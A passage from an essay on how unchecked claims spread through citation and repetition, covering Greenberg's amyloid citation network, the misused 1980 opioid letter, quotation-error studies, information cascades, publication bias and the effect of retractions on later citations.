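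Of the 214 citations to the ten papers, 94 percent went to the four supportive ones, an average of about 50 each, compared with about two for each contrary paper. The laboratory that published one of the contrary papers never cited it again, although it made 104 citations to other experimental papers on the subject. The same laboratory's supportive papers were widely cited, so the neglect seems to have depended on what a paper found and not on who wrote it.

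Authors had passed over the contrary results, though nobody had published a rebuttal of them. Greenberg suggests some innocent reasons. A researcher who looks for something and doesn't find it has little more to write about it. And because no review article mentioned the contrary data, many later authors may not have known the data existed.

The effect was strongest among 17 papers on animals and cell cultures that were supposed to mimic the disease. These papers cited the experimental papers 32 times to justify their models, and 31 of those citations were to the four that supported the claim.

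### Six papers about hiccups

Four review articles by one research group lie on 95 percent of the citation paths in Greenberg's map, and one of them lies on 63 percent. A much smaller network shows how a few papers without data can lie on so many paths.

Suppose six papers discuss whether peppermint tea cures hiccups. Paper A reports a test on patients in which the tea seemed to work, and paper B reports one in which it had no effect. Paper C is a review, and D, E and F are later articles with no new tests. Each of these four cites A and any of the other three that came before it, but no paper cites B.

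| Paper | New data | Papers it cites | Paths from it back to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, the tea works | None | – |
| B | Yes, the tea does nothing | None | – |
| C | No | A | 1 |
| D | No | A, C | 2 |
| E | No | A, C, D | 4 |
| F | No | A, C, D, E | 8 |

A reader of D can reach A by two paths, directly or through C. From E there is one direct path, one through C and two through D. With F included, ten citations create 15 paths to a single experiment. A seventh paper that cited A and everything from C to F would add 16 more. The number of paths roughly doubles with each new paper, while the evidence is still one test in favour and one against.

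If C, D, E and F had cited only the two papers with data, there would be eight citations and eight paths, four leading to each test. Anyone who looked up the references would see that the results disagreed.

The review, C, was the first of the papers without data, so its citations had more influence than those in D, E and F over what later readers could find. If C had also cited B, there would have been eight paths to the contrary test, even if D, E and F had not cited it. If only D had cited B, there would have been four paths, and if only F had, there would have been one.

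The hiccup network also shows why the figure of 220,553 paths is less alarming than it looks. Paths multiply whenever authors cite both an experiment and the reviews that discuss it, and authors do that for true claims too. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations in the amyloid network grew sevenfold and supportive paths grew 777-fold, but much of that difference comes from this multiplication. The split of 94 to 6 percent is better evidence that something went wrong.

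Greenberg tested how much that split mattered. He ranked the papers in the network with a method like those search engines use for web pages, and the ten most authoritative all favoured the claim. He then simulated a version of the network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the contrary findings available at the time. In that version, five of the six contrary papers also ranked as authorities.

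### How citation created facts

Some of the claims in the network had no experiment behind them at all. Greenberg groups these cases under invention and describes several forms of it:

- **Citation transmutation** turns a hypothesis into a fact. The authors of one paper suggested that deposits of beta amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. Later authors cited that paper when they stated flatly that the deposits come before other damage.
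- **Dead end citation** means citing a paper that doesn't address the point. Nine of the 37 citations for the claim about early deposits led to papers that didn't mention the order of events.
- **Back door invention** passes off conference abstracts as full papers, so that readers assume reviewers have seen the methods and data. Authors did this 17 times in seven papers. One reference left out "suppl 1" and the letter A before the page number, which would have told readers that it was an abstract.
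- **Title invention** announces an experimental result in the title of a paper that doesn't report the experiment.
- **Citation diversion** reports a real finding but changes its meaning. One team had found none of the protein in three of five patients, and found it in only a "few fibres" in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation of the claim.

Within ten years, those last three citations had led to 7,848 supportive paths. Greenberg acknowledges that people could disagree about whether a few fibres in two patients confirm anything, but the later authors didn't tell readers how few there were.

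*Micropublications*, a paper on how to record scientific claims so that computers can trace them, redraws the part of the map about early deposits. The papers at the bottom contain no data, though a reader would expect to find it there.

### In grant applications

Greenberg also checked whether the same distortions appeared in grant proposals. He requested 27 funded proposals from the US National Institutes of Health under freedom of information law and received nine. Eight of them contained citation bias or invention.

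The applicants cited experimental papers on the claim 23 times. They cited supportive papers 20 times, presented a contrary paper as supportive twice, and accurately reported contrary evidence once. In one proposal, they wrote that the early build-up of amyloid justified "our focused investigation" of it. One of the two papers they cited presented the early build-up only as a hypothesis. The other called it likely, based on the first.

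This shows that the distortions got into successful proposals. It doesn't show that they helped, because Greenberg had no rejected proposals to compare.

### An extreme case of a common habit

Greenberg did no experiments, and his map can't settle whether the claim is true, since a poorly supported belief can still be right. Monarch Initiative's *Inclusion Body Myositis*, an entry in a database of diseases, now gives reasons to doubt the claim, most of them biological. Nearly all the positive results come from the original laboratory, and a broader search for proteins in damaged parts of the muscle found 213 in unusual amounts without reporting beta amyloid among them. The entry also lists Greenberg's network as a reason for doubt, which is reasonable only as a warning against counting the 200 articles as 200 pieces of evidence.

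Other researchers have found citation bias in many fields. Gøtzsche's *Citation bias* describes a 2017 review of 52 studies, in which papers with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as papers without them. The gap was much larger in the amyloid network, where supportive papers received about 23 times as many citations as contrary ones.

Citations can also favor unsupportive trials. Gøtzsche cites a study which found that reviews of pneumococcal vaccines were twice as likely to cite an unsupportive trial as a supportive one, perhaps because the unsupportive trials were newer. Papers can also be missed without bias. The 2017 review missed Gøtzsche's own early study of citation bias, although three of the papers it included had cited that study.

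Dong, Huang and Zhou (2018) repeated Greenberg's analysis at the University of Illinois. Their summary describes the misleading claim as part of "Alzheimer's science research", but the claim was about muscle. Its only connection to Alzheimer's disease is that the same protein builds up in the brain.

### Five sentences about hospital patients

On 10 January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*, a letter by two Boston University researchers (Porter and Jick, 1980). They had looked through the records of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four "reasonably well documented" cases of addiction, one of them major. They concluded that addiction is rare in medical patients without such a history.

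Four in 11,882 is about one in 3,000, but the letter doesn't quite support that rate. The four cases were all in people with no history of addiction, while the 11,882 seem to include everyone who received a narcotic. Porter and Jick didn't say how many of them had been addicted before. They also didn't define addiction or mention following patients after discharge. David Juurlink, a drug-safety researcher in Toronto, told CBS News that hospital databases in 1980 were too limited to rule out further cases.

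The setting matters even more to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe months of opioids for a bad back. Hospital staff controlled the drugs, and as Slate's *Bad Footnotes Can Be Deadly* (2017) points out, the patients weren't taking them home. Porter and Jick mentioned the hospital in their first sentence and the patients' history in their last. The letter's title mentioned neither, so anyone who read only the title missed both conditions.

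### What 608 papers made of it

In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, a letter to the same journal, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017) counted 608 papers that had cited Porter and Jick by March 2017. Two reviewers independently judged how each paper had presented Porter and Jick's conclusions.

In 439 of the papers (72.2 percent), the authors cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. In 491 (80.8 percent), they didn't mention that the patients had been in hospital. In at least 322 papers, more than half of the total, they must have done both.

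For comparison, the team looked at eleven other letters that the journal had published at about the same time and found a median of 11 citations. Citations of Porter and Jick rose sharply after the launch of OxyContin, a long-acting opioid, in 1995.

Some authors did worse than omit that the letter's patients were in hospital. The Cullman Times' *How the opioid crisis traces back to a five-sentence scholarly letter* (2017) quotes a 1998 article's claim that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". That contradicts the letter, which reported addiction in four patients with no history of it. The press also made the letter sound more substantial than it was. Slate, drawing on the journalist Sam Quinones, reports that *Scientific American* called it "an extensive study" in 1990 and *Time* called it "a landmark study" in 2001.

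A misprint suggests that many authors who cited the letter hadn't read it. The anthropologist Ole Bjørn Rekdal noticed that a 1990 World Health Organization report gave the letter's title as "Addiction Rate in Patients Treated with Narcotics", with "Rate" in place of "Rare". The same error then appeared in scientific papers, textbooks and websites for patients. According to Slate, Rekdal thinks later authors took both the reference and its interpretation from the WHO report or another secondary source. The misprinted title also made the letter sound like a careful calculation of how often addiction occurs.

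Until 2010 the journal's online archive didn't reach back to 1980, so checking the original meant finding a paper copy in a library. That explains some of the copying, though a doctor who relied on the letter for such an important point had good reason to find it.

"Pseudoaddiction", a term from 1989, spread in much the same way. It is the idea that a patient who seems to crave opioids may really be in pain that doctors have failed to treat. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that discussed it. Only 18 added to the idea or questioned it, and none of those 18 tested it.

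### How much harm did the letter do?

Leung and colleagues wrote that they "believe" the pattern of citation contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears about addiction. Juurlink, one of the team, made a stronger claim to CBS News, calling the letter the key piece of literature that helped manufacturers persuade doctors.

In *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, Becker and Fiellin (2017) doubted that the letter had a profound effect on care by itself. They saw it as typical of the ways drug companies and others had influenced doctors. We can't tell from the count which view is right, because it covers papers and not prescriptions, and marketing could have increased both. In 2007 the maker of OxyContin and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

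News reports then altered the Toronto findings too. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets That It Fed The Opioid Crisis* said that, according to the study, misrepresentations of the letter "led to" a dramatic increase in prescribing. BuzzFeed News' *How 2 Science Papers From The ‘80s Helped Spark The Opioid Crisis* reported that about 80 percent of the citations used the letter uncritically to justify the drugs. The correct share was 72 percent, and 80 percent was the share of papers that didn't mention the hospital.

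### The journal's warning

When the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the Toronto count in June 2017, it also placed a note above the 1980 letter. In the note, the journal warns readers, "for reasons of public health", that people have "heavily and uncritically cited" the letter as evidence that addiction is rare with opioid therapy, and links to the new study.

Retraction Watch, in *NEJM issues unusual warning for readers about 1980 letter on opioid addiction*, said it had never seen this type of note. The journal was objecting only to how others had used the letter, and hadn't retracted it or found a mistake in it. According to BeyondTHC's *The One-Paragraph Letter from 1980 That Fueled the Opioid Crisis*, the note was the only one of its kind that Jeffrey Drazen had added in 17 years as editor.

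The warning came 37 years after the letter and 14 years after a book by the journalist Barry Meier had drawn attention to the letter's misuse. Quinones traced its history again in 2015. Leung and colleagues added the count. *A cautionary tale*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, remarked that an undergraduate could have done the work in a few hours. That underrates the work of two reviewers with 608 papers to read, but nobody had done it before.

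Nobody seems to have published a similar count for the years since the warning, so the warning's effect is unknown. A simple before-and-after comparison wouldn't be enough to measure it, because Leung and colleagues found that approving citations had already become much less common in the years before 2017. A low number afterwards could just continue that trend. The total number of citations would be even less useful, because authors may now cite the letter as a famous example of misuse. Someone would have to read the new papers and sort them the same way.

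### How often medical papers misquote their sources

The amyloid claim and the opioid letter became famous because so much went wrong. For ordinary references, the latest estimate of how often medical papers misreport their sources comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), which combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations checked against their sources. A "quotation" here is any statement that an author supports with a reference, whether or not it uses the source's words.

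About 16.9 percent of the quotations were wrong. 8.0 percent of all quotations had a major error, which usually means that the source doesn't support the statement at all. Minor errors are slips such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also counted it as an error to cite a paper that was only repeating the fact from somewhere else.

The same two researchers had published a much higher estimate ten years earlier. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put total errors at 25.4 percent and major errors at 11.9 percent. Most of the fall comes from a change in the denominator rather than from authors becoming more careful.

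Authors often cite the same source more than once. In the studies that reported it, each reference supported an average of 1.56 quotations. If a paper has 100 references and 156 quotations, 25 of them wrong, dividing the errors by references gives 25 percent, while dividing by quotations gives 16 percent. Mogull (2017) had pointed out in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* that earlier reviews mixed the two methods, and calculated an error rate of 14.5 percent after correcting for this. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the rate for their old set of studies using quotations, it fell from 25.4 to 17.0 percent. They found no sign that accuracy had improved since the 1980s.

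Results vary widely around the average, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from 5 to 46 percent. They also left out studies of how people quote a single famous paper, since researchers may pick such papers because they already suspect a problem. The study of the opioid letter is of this kind, so its 80.8 percent doesn't contradict the 16.9 percent average. Omitting the hospital setting also wouldn't always count as a quotation error if the rest of the sentence was accurate.

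### From journals to newspapers and parliaments

Greenberg's method depends on authors saying where a claim came from. Six of the thirteen statements of the AI survey figure compared earlier named no source or mentioned only an unnamed survey. On a citation map these six, including Lord Strasburger's speech, would be isolated points. The speech must have had some source, but the map couldn't show it.

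The Toronto method is easier to transfer because it doesn't need a trail of references. Researchers could search Hansard for every speech that mentions the survey of AI researchers, then have two people independently record whether each speaker gave the year, the cause of the disaster and the outcomes it included. That would replace a single example from the House of Lords with a measure of how often speakers give these details. Newspapers would be harder to cover, and talks and podcasts harder still, since no index lists them all.

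Copied mistakes help trace the source of a claim in both settings. The misspelling "Osbourne" links TechRadar's article on the 47 percent of jobs to the White House report, just as "Rate" links later papers to the WHO. When a speech cites no sources, a shared mistake may be the only clue. The mistake has to be unusual, because two people could easily arrive at a phrase like "a majority" separately.

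The concept of citation bias is harder to apply outside journals. A paper on beta amyloid has room to mention contrary experiments, and its readers expect it to. A peer with a few minutes to speak has to choose what to mention, and everyone in the chamber knows that speakers choose what helps their case. The concept fits briefings and reference pages better because they have more space and many speakers rely on them. A fair briefing on the 10 percent figure would also mention the 2019 survey, which had a much lower median.

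The estimate of one error in six applies only to authors who had to supply references and usually had to get past reviewers. Politicians and reporters work without those checks, so their rate could well be higher, but nobody has measured it. A false statement that cites no source also doesn't count as a misquotation in Baethge and Jergas's sense.

Experience can also correct a medical claim in a way that it can't correct an estimate of the chance of human extinction. Approving citations of the opioid letter became rarer as doctors saw for themselves how addictive the drugs could be. But a decade without disaster would barely help anyone tell whether the chance of disaster in that decade had been 10 percent or 1 percent, because a safe decade would be likely in both cases, with a 90 percent chance in the first and 99 percent in the second.

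## Why careful people repeat a number they have not checked

Checking a source takes time. A doctor who wanted to check the opioid letter in the 1990s, for example, had to find a 1980 journal in a library. Most people who quote a risk figure in a speech or an article are short of time, and it is often reasonable for them to trust someone who has already used the figure. Several models show how this trust can spread a claim that hardly anyone has examined. The models assume different reasons for copying, so they imply different ways to stop it.

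### When copying is the best choice

Sensible people can all make the same mistake if they learn from one another's decisions, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In their model, people take turns choosing between two actions. Each person sees what earlier people chose and has one private piece of evidence, which is right with probability *p*.

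Suppose several politicians' aides decide, one after another, whether to put a figure in a speech. At first, they consider the figure as likely to be sound as unsound. Each aide makes a quick check that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. Each sees the earlier aides' decisions but not the results of their checks. The figure is sound, but none of the aides knows this.

- Ruth goes first and has only her own check to rely on. She uses the figure with probability 0.7 and drops it with probability 0.3.
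- Omar can work out from Ruth's decision what her check showed. If his own check agrees, he does as she did. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin. The probability that both use the figure is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595. The probability that both drop it is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195. That leaves 0.21 for the cases in which they disagree.
- Lena sees that Ruth and Omar both used the figure, but her own check came out against it. Two uses in a row have a probability of 0.595 if the figure is sound and 0.195 if it is unsound. A bad result from her own check has a probability of 0.3 if the figure is sound and 0.7 if it isn't. Multiplying gives 0.1785 against 0.1365, so the figure is still 57 percent likely to be sound. Lena uses it, as she would have done whatever her check showed.

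The fourth aide learns nothing from Lena's decision and so is in the same position as she was. That aide uses the figure too, and so does everyone afterwards, which is called an information cascade. If Ruth and Omar had both dropped the figure, a wrong cascade would have begun in the same way. If they had disagreed, their decisions would have cancelled out, and Lena would have decided as if she were first.

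| Aides so far | Correct cascade | Wrong cascade | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0.04% |

Adding many more aides would hardly change the last row. About a quarter of cascades would still be wrong, and a cascade is right only slightly more often than a single aide's check.

If 100 aides checked the figure separately and then voted, the majority would be wrong only about once in 64,000 votes. The vote draws on all 100 checks, while the cascade draws on only the first few. This advantage depends on the aides' mistakes being independent. If they all consulted the same misleading web page, their vote would be no more reliable than one check. AI researchers read many of the same papers, and those who took the 2023 survey could have seen press reports of the 2022 results, so the survey collected fewer independent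 judgements than it had respondents.

An expert who speaks first can make the outcome worse. If Ruth's check is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's is right 70 percent of the time, Omar and everyone after him do best to follow her, and the group is right 71 percent of the time. If Ruth's check is right only 69 percent of the time, Omar relies on his own check. Later aides then learn from at least two checks, and the cascade is right about 80 percent of the time. A newspaper essay by famous writers could have a similar effect if readers defer to it and never bring up what they know themselves.

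Because a cascade rests on little evidence, good public evidence can easily break it. Suppose a published report finds the figure unsound. If such reports are right more than 57 percent of the time, the next aide will drop the figure if their own check also found it unsound. If the reports are right more than 88 percent of the time, the aide will drop it even if their own check found it sound. These thresholds don't depend on how many people have joined the cascade.

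Bikhchandani and colleagues also calculated the effect of occasional public evidence that is no better than one person's private evidence. With *p* = 0.75 and no public evidence, the 1,000th person has an 81 percent chance of being in a correct cascade. That chance rises to 86 percent with an average of one public release per 1,000 people, and to 98 percent with an average of ten.

The model's main limitation is that it gives each person only two options. When people can choose from a continuous range, their choices generally converge on the right one, because small adjustments reveal what each person knows. Hinton made this kind of adjustment when he lowered his public estimate to allow for other people's views. But someone quoting a survey can't honestly change 10 percent to 8, so they can only repeat the figure or leave it out. The model also assumes that everybody has some evidence of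 their own, but many people who repeat a figure have none.

### The same misprint 78 times

Identical misprints in reference lists can give some idea of how many scientists skip even a quick check. Anyone can mistype a page number, but when dozens of papers contain the same wrong number, most of their authors probably copied it. In *Read before you cite!* (2003), Simkin and Roychowdhury used these repeated misprints to estimate how many people had read a paper before citing it.

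The main example in "Read Before You Cite!", by Simkin and Roychowdhury, was a famous physics paper from 1973 with about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained misprints, but there were only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The simplest estimate assumes that the first author to make each misprint had read the paper and that everyone who repeated it had not. By that estimate, 45 of the 196, or 23 percent, had read it.

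A fuller model allows for copiers introducing new misprints. It assumes that each new author finds the reference in a randomly chosen earlier paper, then either reads the original or copies the reference as it stands. Under this model, an estimated 22 percent of citing authors read the original, or 17 percent after adjusting for the limited number of citations so far. Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that "only about 20% of citers read the original".

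They put the chance of accidentally repeating someone else's misprint in a four-digit page number at 1 in 10,000. That is too low if only one digit is wrong, because there are just 36 such misprints and some are more common than others. Some of the repeats may therefore be coincidences, but coincidence is very unlikely to explain 78 occurrences of the same misprint.

A bigger problem is that copying a reference doesn't prove that someone hasn't read the paper. A physicist may have read the 1973 paper as a student and, years later, copied the citation from a colleague's reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that, before the internet, copying a citation from a list took almost as much effort as copying it from the original paper. That is true only for someone who already has the original at hand. Their better argument is that anyone who had used an incorrect reference to find the paper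 would probably have noticed the mistake.

Their 20 percent is an estimate of the share of people who took the reference from a trusted source, such as the paper itself or a major database. They count all of these people as readers, including those who copied the reference from a database without opening the paper. The estimate also misses people who had read the paper but copied a colleague's misprint.

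Simkin and Roychowdhury later described their result more cautiously. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, they estimate the share of citations that authors copied, and acknowledge a "lively public debate" about whether copying means not reading. Their *Theory of citing* (2011) mentions an online discussion titled "Scientists Don't Read the Papers They Cite", which omits the 20 percent who supposedly did read them.

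### When doubt is embarrassing

People may also repeat a claim that they privately doubt. Kuran and Sunstein start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Each repetition can therefore make a claim seem more likely without adding any evidence. Some people then repeat the claim because others seem to believe it, and some because they want to avoid disapproval.

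An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may call it dangerous in case the public later decides it was. Kuran and Sunstein call this "reputational insurance". When doubters keep quiet, other people hear fewer reasons for doubt, and in time those who might have questioned the claim may never think to.

Campaigners start many of these cascades by choosing striking cases, passing selected information to reporters and repeating a simple message. Kuran and Sunstein think many, perhaps most, campaigners believe their own warnings. They add that a campaign can do good, for example by drawing attention to a real danger that people are too embarrassed to discuss.

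One of their cases is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples to control ripening and colour. In February 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, published *Intolerable Risk*, a study of the risk to young children from pesticides in food. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported on the study in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump.

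According to Kuran and Sunstein, the group put the risk of cancer at 1 in 4,200 exposed children. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed the evidence and put it at 1 in 111,000, and later at 1 in 250,000. But demand for apples had already collapsed by the EPA's first announcement, and Alar's manufacturer stopped selling it for use in the United States later that year. Kuran and Sunstein explain that no official wants to seem careless about children's health, so few people were willing to urge calm.

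Three years before their article, the journalist Elliott Negin gave the opposite account in *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 1996). Negin accepted that the public had overreacted, but pointed out that the EPA had decided to ban Alar because long-term exposure posed "unacceptable risks to public health". According to NRDC's *All About Alar*, the agency had also proposed a ban years before the broadcast, after investigating Alar in 1984, but then backed down.

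In Negin's view, the claim that Alar had been a false alarm was the one that spread by repetition. He found about eighty articles and reviews from 1995 and 1996 that commented on whether Alar had been dangerous, and all but a handful treated the scare as unfounded. He quoted a critic of the public relations business who attributed this to a food industry campaign.

Both accounts can be largely right. The usual federal limit was one extra cancer per million people, so a risk of 1 in 250,000 was four times too high for the EPA, but it was also about sixty times lower than the figure Kuran and Sunstein attribute to the campaigners. In one footnote they mention the opposing view of Alar, and in another they say readers who reject one example can still accept the theory. That is a fair defence, but it leaves no simple way to recognise a harmful cascade, because each side in the Alar dispute could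 say the other was in one.

Kuran and Sunstein, who were writing about how false beliefs spread, also got the campaigners' figure wrong. They wrote that, by the group's estimate, between 4,700 and 6,200 preschool children exposed to Alar "will develop cancer by age six". A 1989 Los Angeles Times report, *Preschoolers Face 'Intolerable Risk' From Pesticides, Group Says*, described the estimate as 5,500 to 6,200 children who might get cancer at some point in their lives because of eight pesticides they ate before the age of six. Kuran and Sunstein cited two books rather than the study, so the mistake may have started in those books.

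Negin's count changed too. An article by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows dated all eighty articles to 1995.

The American Council on Science and Health had called the scare a false alarm. A passage on its website misquotes Negin's "roughly eighty" as "roughly eight".

A different objection is that people's fears about risk don't depend only on numbers. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) argues that rules about risk also endorse some people's values over others', and that Sunstein's reliance on expert cost-benefit analysis overlooks this. A lower estimate of the risk may not sway someone who objects on principle to chemicals on food.

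Kuran and Sunstein recommend using anonymous polls to find out what people privately think. The published answers to the AI survey are anonymous, so reputational pressure is more likely to affect who quotes the 10 percent figure than what the respondents said. But anonymity doesn't remove the influence of what respondents had already heard.

### When negative results stay in the drawer

Readers can also go wrong by trusting published evidence without knowing what is missing. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled a scientific community that tests one claim repeatedly. Researchers publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers update their beliefs correctly after each publication, except that they don't allow for the missing results. Testing stops when they are almost certain the claim is true or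 false.

Suppose the claim is false and researchers test it 1,000 times. Each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly supporting the claim, so about 50 tests come out positive and 950 negative. If researchers publish all the positive results but only a tenth of the negative ones, readers see about 50 positive results and 95 negative ones.

Those readers still become convinced that the claim is true. A positive result is 12 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (60 percent versus 5 percent), so it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12. A negative result multiplies those odds by only 0.42 (40 percent versus 95 percent). It takes almost three negative results to cancel one positive result, and readers see fewer than two.

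By this arithmetic, belief in the false claim stops rising on average when researchers publish about 15 percent of the negative results, though some false claims are still accepted by chance at that rate. For these error rates, Nissen and colleagues put the threshold at about 20 percent when readers demand strong evidence, and higher when tests are less reliable. They cite a study of antidepressant trials in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative ones were published as negative.

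When the share of negative results that journals publish is below the threshold, demanding more evidence doesn't help, because the extra evidence is skewed in the same way. If questionable analysis raises the real false positive rate to 25 percent while papers report 5 percent, some false claims gain acceptance even if researchers publish every result. Journals can help by becoming more willing to publish negative results as a claim nears acceptance, when such results are more surprising.

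The model leaves out some things that protect science from false claims. Researchers may lose interest in a doubtful claim before anyone accepts it, and an accepted falsehood may later clash with other findings. The model also concerns claims that experiments can test, and the probability of human extinction is not one of them.

The closest parallel in the AI debate is selective quotation. Readers of papers on the amyloid claim rarely saw the experiments that contradicted it. Similarly, people who saw only the talk or the essays of 2023 saw the survey's 10 percent median but not its 5 percent medians.

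### Sound numbers spread too

A widely repeated number may still be right. Textbooks copy the speed of light from one another, and few textbook writers have measured it. In the model by Nissen and colleagues, the community almost always accepts true claims. In the example of the aides, someone who sees a cascade in favour of a figure should raise their estimate of the probability that it is sound from 50 to 75 percent. Repetition in that example is weak evidence for the figure, and it is a mistake to treat the thousandth repetition as further evidence.

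### What a correction would do

If people repeat the figure because they reasonably trust others who use it, one authoritative correction should make its use fall quickly, however common it had been. People would have to see the correction, and its source would have to be much more reliable than their own checks. A correction from a less reliable source would only lead them to consult their own evidence again.

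If people copy a figure without looking at the original, a correction published there will not reach most of them. Suppose 1,000 documents contain an error, a fifth of new authors look at the corrected original, and the rest copy from a randomly chosen document. Of the next 1,000 documents, about 740 will still contain the error. The total number of documents would have to grow 32-fold before half of them were correct. Correcting the few documents that most people copy from would work much faster.

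When people are embarrassed to express doubt, an authoritative statement may change their minds without changing what they say. In 1980 an expert panel endorsed none of the reports of serious illness at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to an old chemical dump. President Carter still ordered the relocation of 700 more families that year. Kuran and Sunstein note that a denial from the chemical industry could even have increased suspicion. Their theory implies that a correction works better when it comes from someone the believers trust, or when an anonymous poll shows that many others have doubts.

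If selective publication is the problem, one contrary result will rarely be enough to correct readers' beliefs. With the error rates above, three positive results leave readers almost certain of a claim, and it takes nine negative results to bring them back to even odds. A single report listing all the unpublished tests could have the same effect.

Different data would point to each explanation:

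| Observation | Likely reason for copying |
|---|---|
| Use falls soon after a credible correction, even if the figure was very common | People were following others' choices |
| The same slips recur, and the error disappears only after a relay corrects it | People were copying without checking |
| People doubt the figure in an anonymous poll but repeat it in public | Doubt was embarrassing |
| A full list of results includes many that people never quote | People were seeing or choosing a skewed selection |

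The age of a figure could also help distinguish the first explanation, a cascade, from social pressure. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that conformity enforced by disapproval grows stronger as more people join, while a cascade stays as fragile as it was at the start.

An experiment would give clearer answers than records of who said what. Researchers could send a correction to a random half of the reporters who had used a figure, then privately ask all of them what they believed and track what they wrote. If the corrected group changed both its beliefs and its articles, missing information was the main problem. If it changed only its beliefs, something else, such as fear of disapproval, was keeping the figure in print.

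## Which correction practices have slowed a figure

Researchers in Oxford have run a similar experiment with scientists who cited retracted papers, rather than reporters who cited a risk figure. A retraction is a journal's announcement that readers should no longer rely on a paper. *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations*, by DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, describes a randomised trial of 15,921 retracted papers. For half of these, the team emailed scientists who had cited the paper about the retraction. It sent almost 247,000 emails in early 2024, waited three months so that articles already in press could appear, and then counted new citations for a year.

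The emails made no significant difference, even though 81 percent of the 15,667 scientists who replied said they hadn't known about any of the retractions. Only about 6 percent of the emails got a reply, so the share among all recipients could be quite different, but many clearly hadn't known.

The most likely explanation is that the emails went to the wrong people. Someone who has already cited a paper may never cite it again, and the next citation usually comes from somebody else, who got no email. DeVito and colleagues mention another possibility, that reference-management software already warns many scientists about retractions, which would help both groups equally. If the first explanation is right, writing to every newspaper that printed the 10 percent figure would do little to stop other newspapers from printing it.

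Journals had already retracted the papers in both groups of the trial, so it tested the effect of the emails, not of retraction. The only evidence on retraction comes from comparisons without random assignment, but several of them suggest a substantial effect.

### What retraction does to citations

*Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2022) summarises two biomedical studies that matched retracted papers with similar papers that had not been retracted. After retraction, the retracted papers received 65 percent fewer citations a year than their matches in one study and 69 percent fewer in the other.

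*Assessing the impact of retraction on the citation of randomized controlled trial reports* (Fairhurst, Torgerson and Mott, 2018) tracked monthly citations of 218 retracted papers. In the month after retraction, citations were 23 percent below the level predicted by the earlier trend, and they fell by a further 1.9 percent each month for two years. Together, these declines would leave citations at about half the expected level after two years.

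The sudden drop came from authors with many retractions, whose papers lost 48 percent of their citations at once. Citations of the other papers showed no immediate change but then fell by 1.8 percent a month, which would leave them about a third below trend after two years. Fairhurst and colleagues suggest that media attention to famous frauds may be part of the reason. An ordinary retraction usually gets only a notice on a web page.

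Numerous retractions don't guarantee a drop in citations, however. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) describes a study of 172 papers by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of them, attached warnings to 79 and left 70 alone. In the study, citations to the flagged and unflagged papers rose and fell in much the same way, with little sign that any type of notice had affected them.

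Timing may account for that. The notices appeared on average five years after publication, and citations to these papers peak at about four to five and a half years. If a journal waits until the peak, citations will fall whatever it does, and the results will already be in other articles and databases. Jodi Schneider, who studies the quality of scientific information at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, doubted that one author's papers were representative. They include only 23 retractions, too few to overturn the larger studies, but they do show how a late notice can fail.

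Retraction is also the wrong remedy for most misquoted figures. Journals reserve it for misconduct or for errors serious enough to invalidate a paper's conclusions. Nobody has found such an error in the survey of AI researchers. Withdrawing the survey because a newspaper misdescribed it would remove the document readers need to check the newspaper's account.

### Public attention runs out first

Citations build up over years, but most press coverage comes early. Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022), in *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, traced mentions of 3,851 retracted papers in the news, on social media, on blogs and in reference works such as Wikipedia, and matched each paper with others from the same journal. By the time they were retracted, most papers had already received the attention they were going to get. Discussion often picked up again at that point, but it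 was mainly about the retraction itself. Peng and colleagues therefore conclude that retraction is not an effective way to reduce online attention to a faulty paper.

In the first six months after publication, papers that journals later retracted received more mentions than the matched papers, including in news outlets known for good science reporting. Attention may lead to retraction, because a widely discussed paper has more readers who might spot a mistake, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that reporters prefer bad research.

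Some of those readers objected early. A larger share of the Twitter posts about these papers were critical, months before any retraction. The same happened on a smaller scale with the ransomware paper, which security researchers attacked in public before MIT Sloan took it down.

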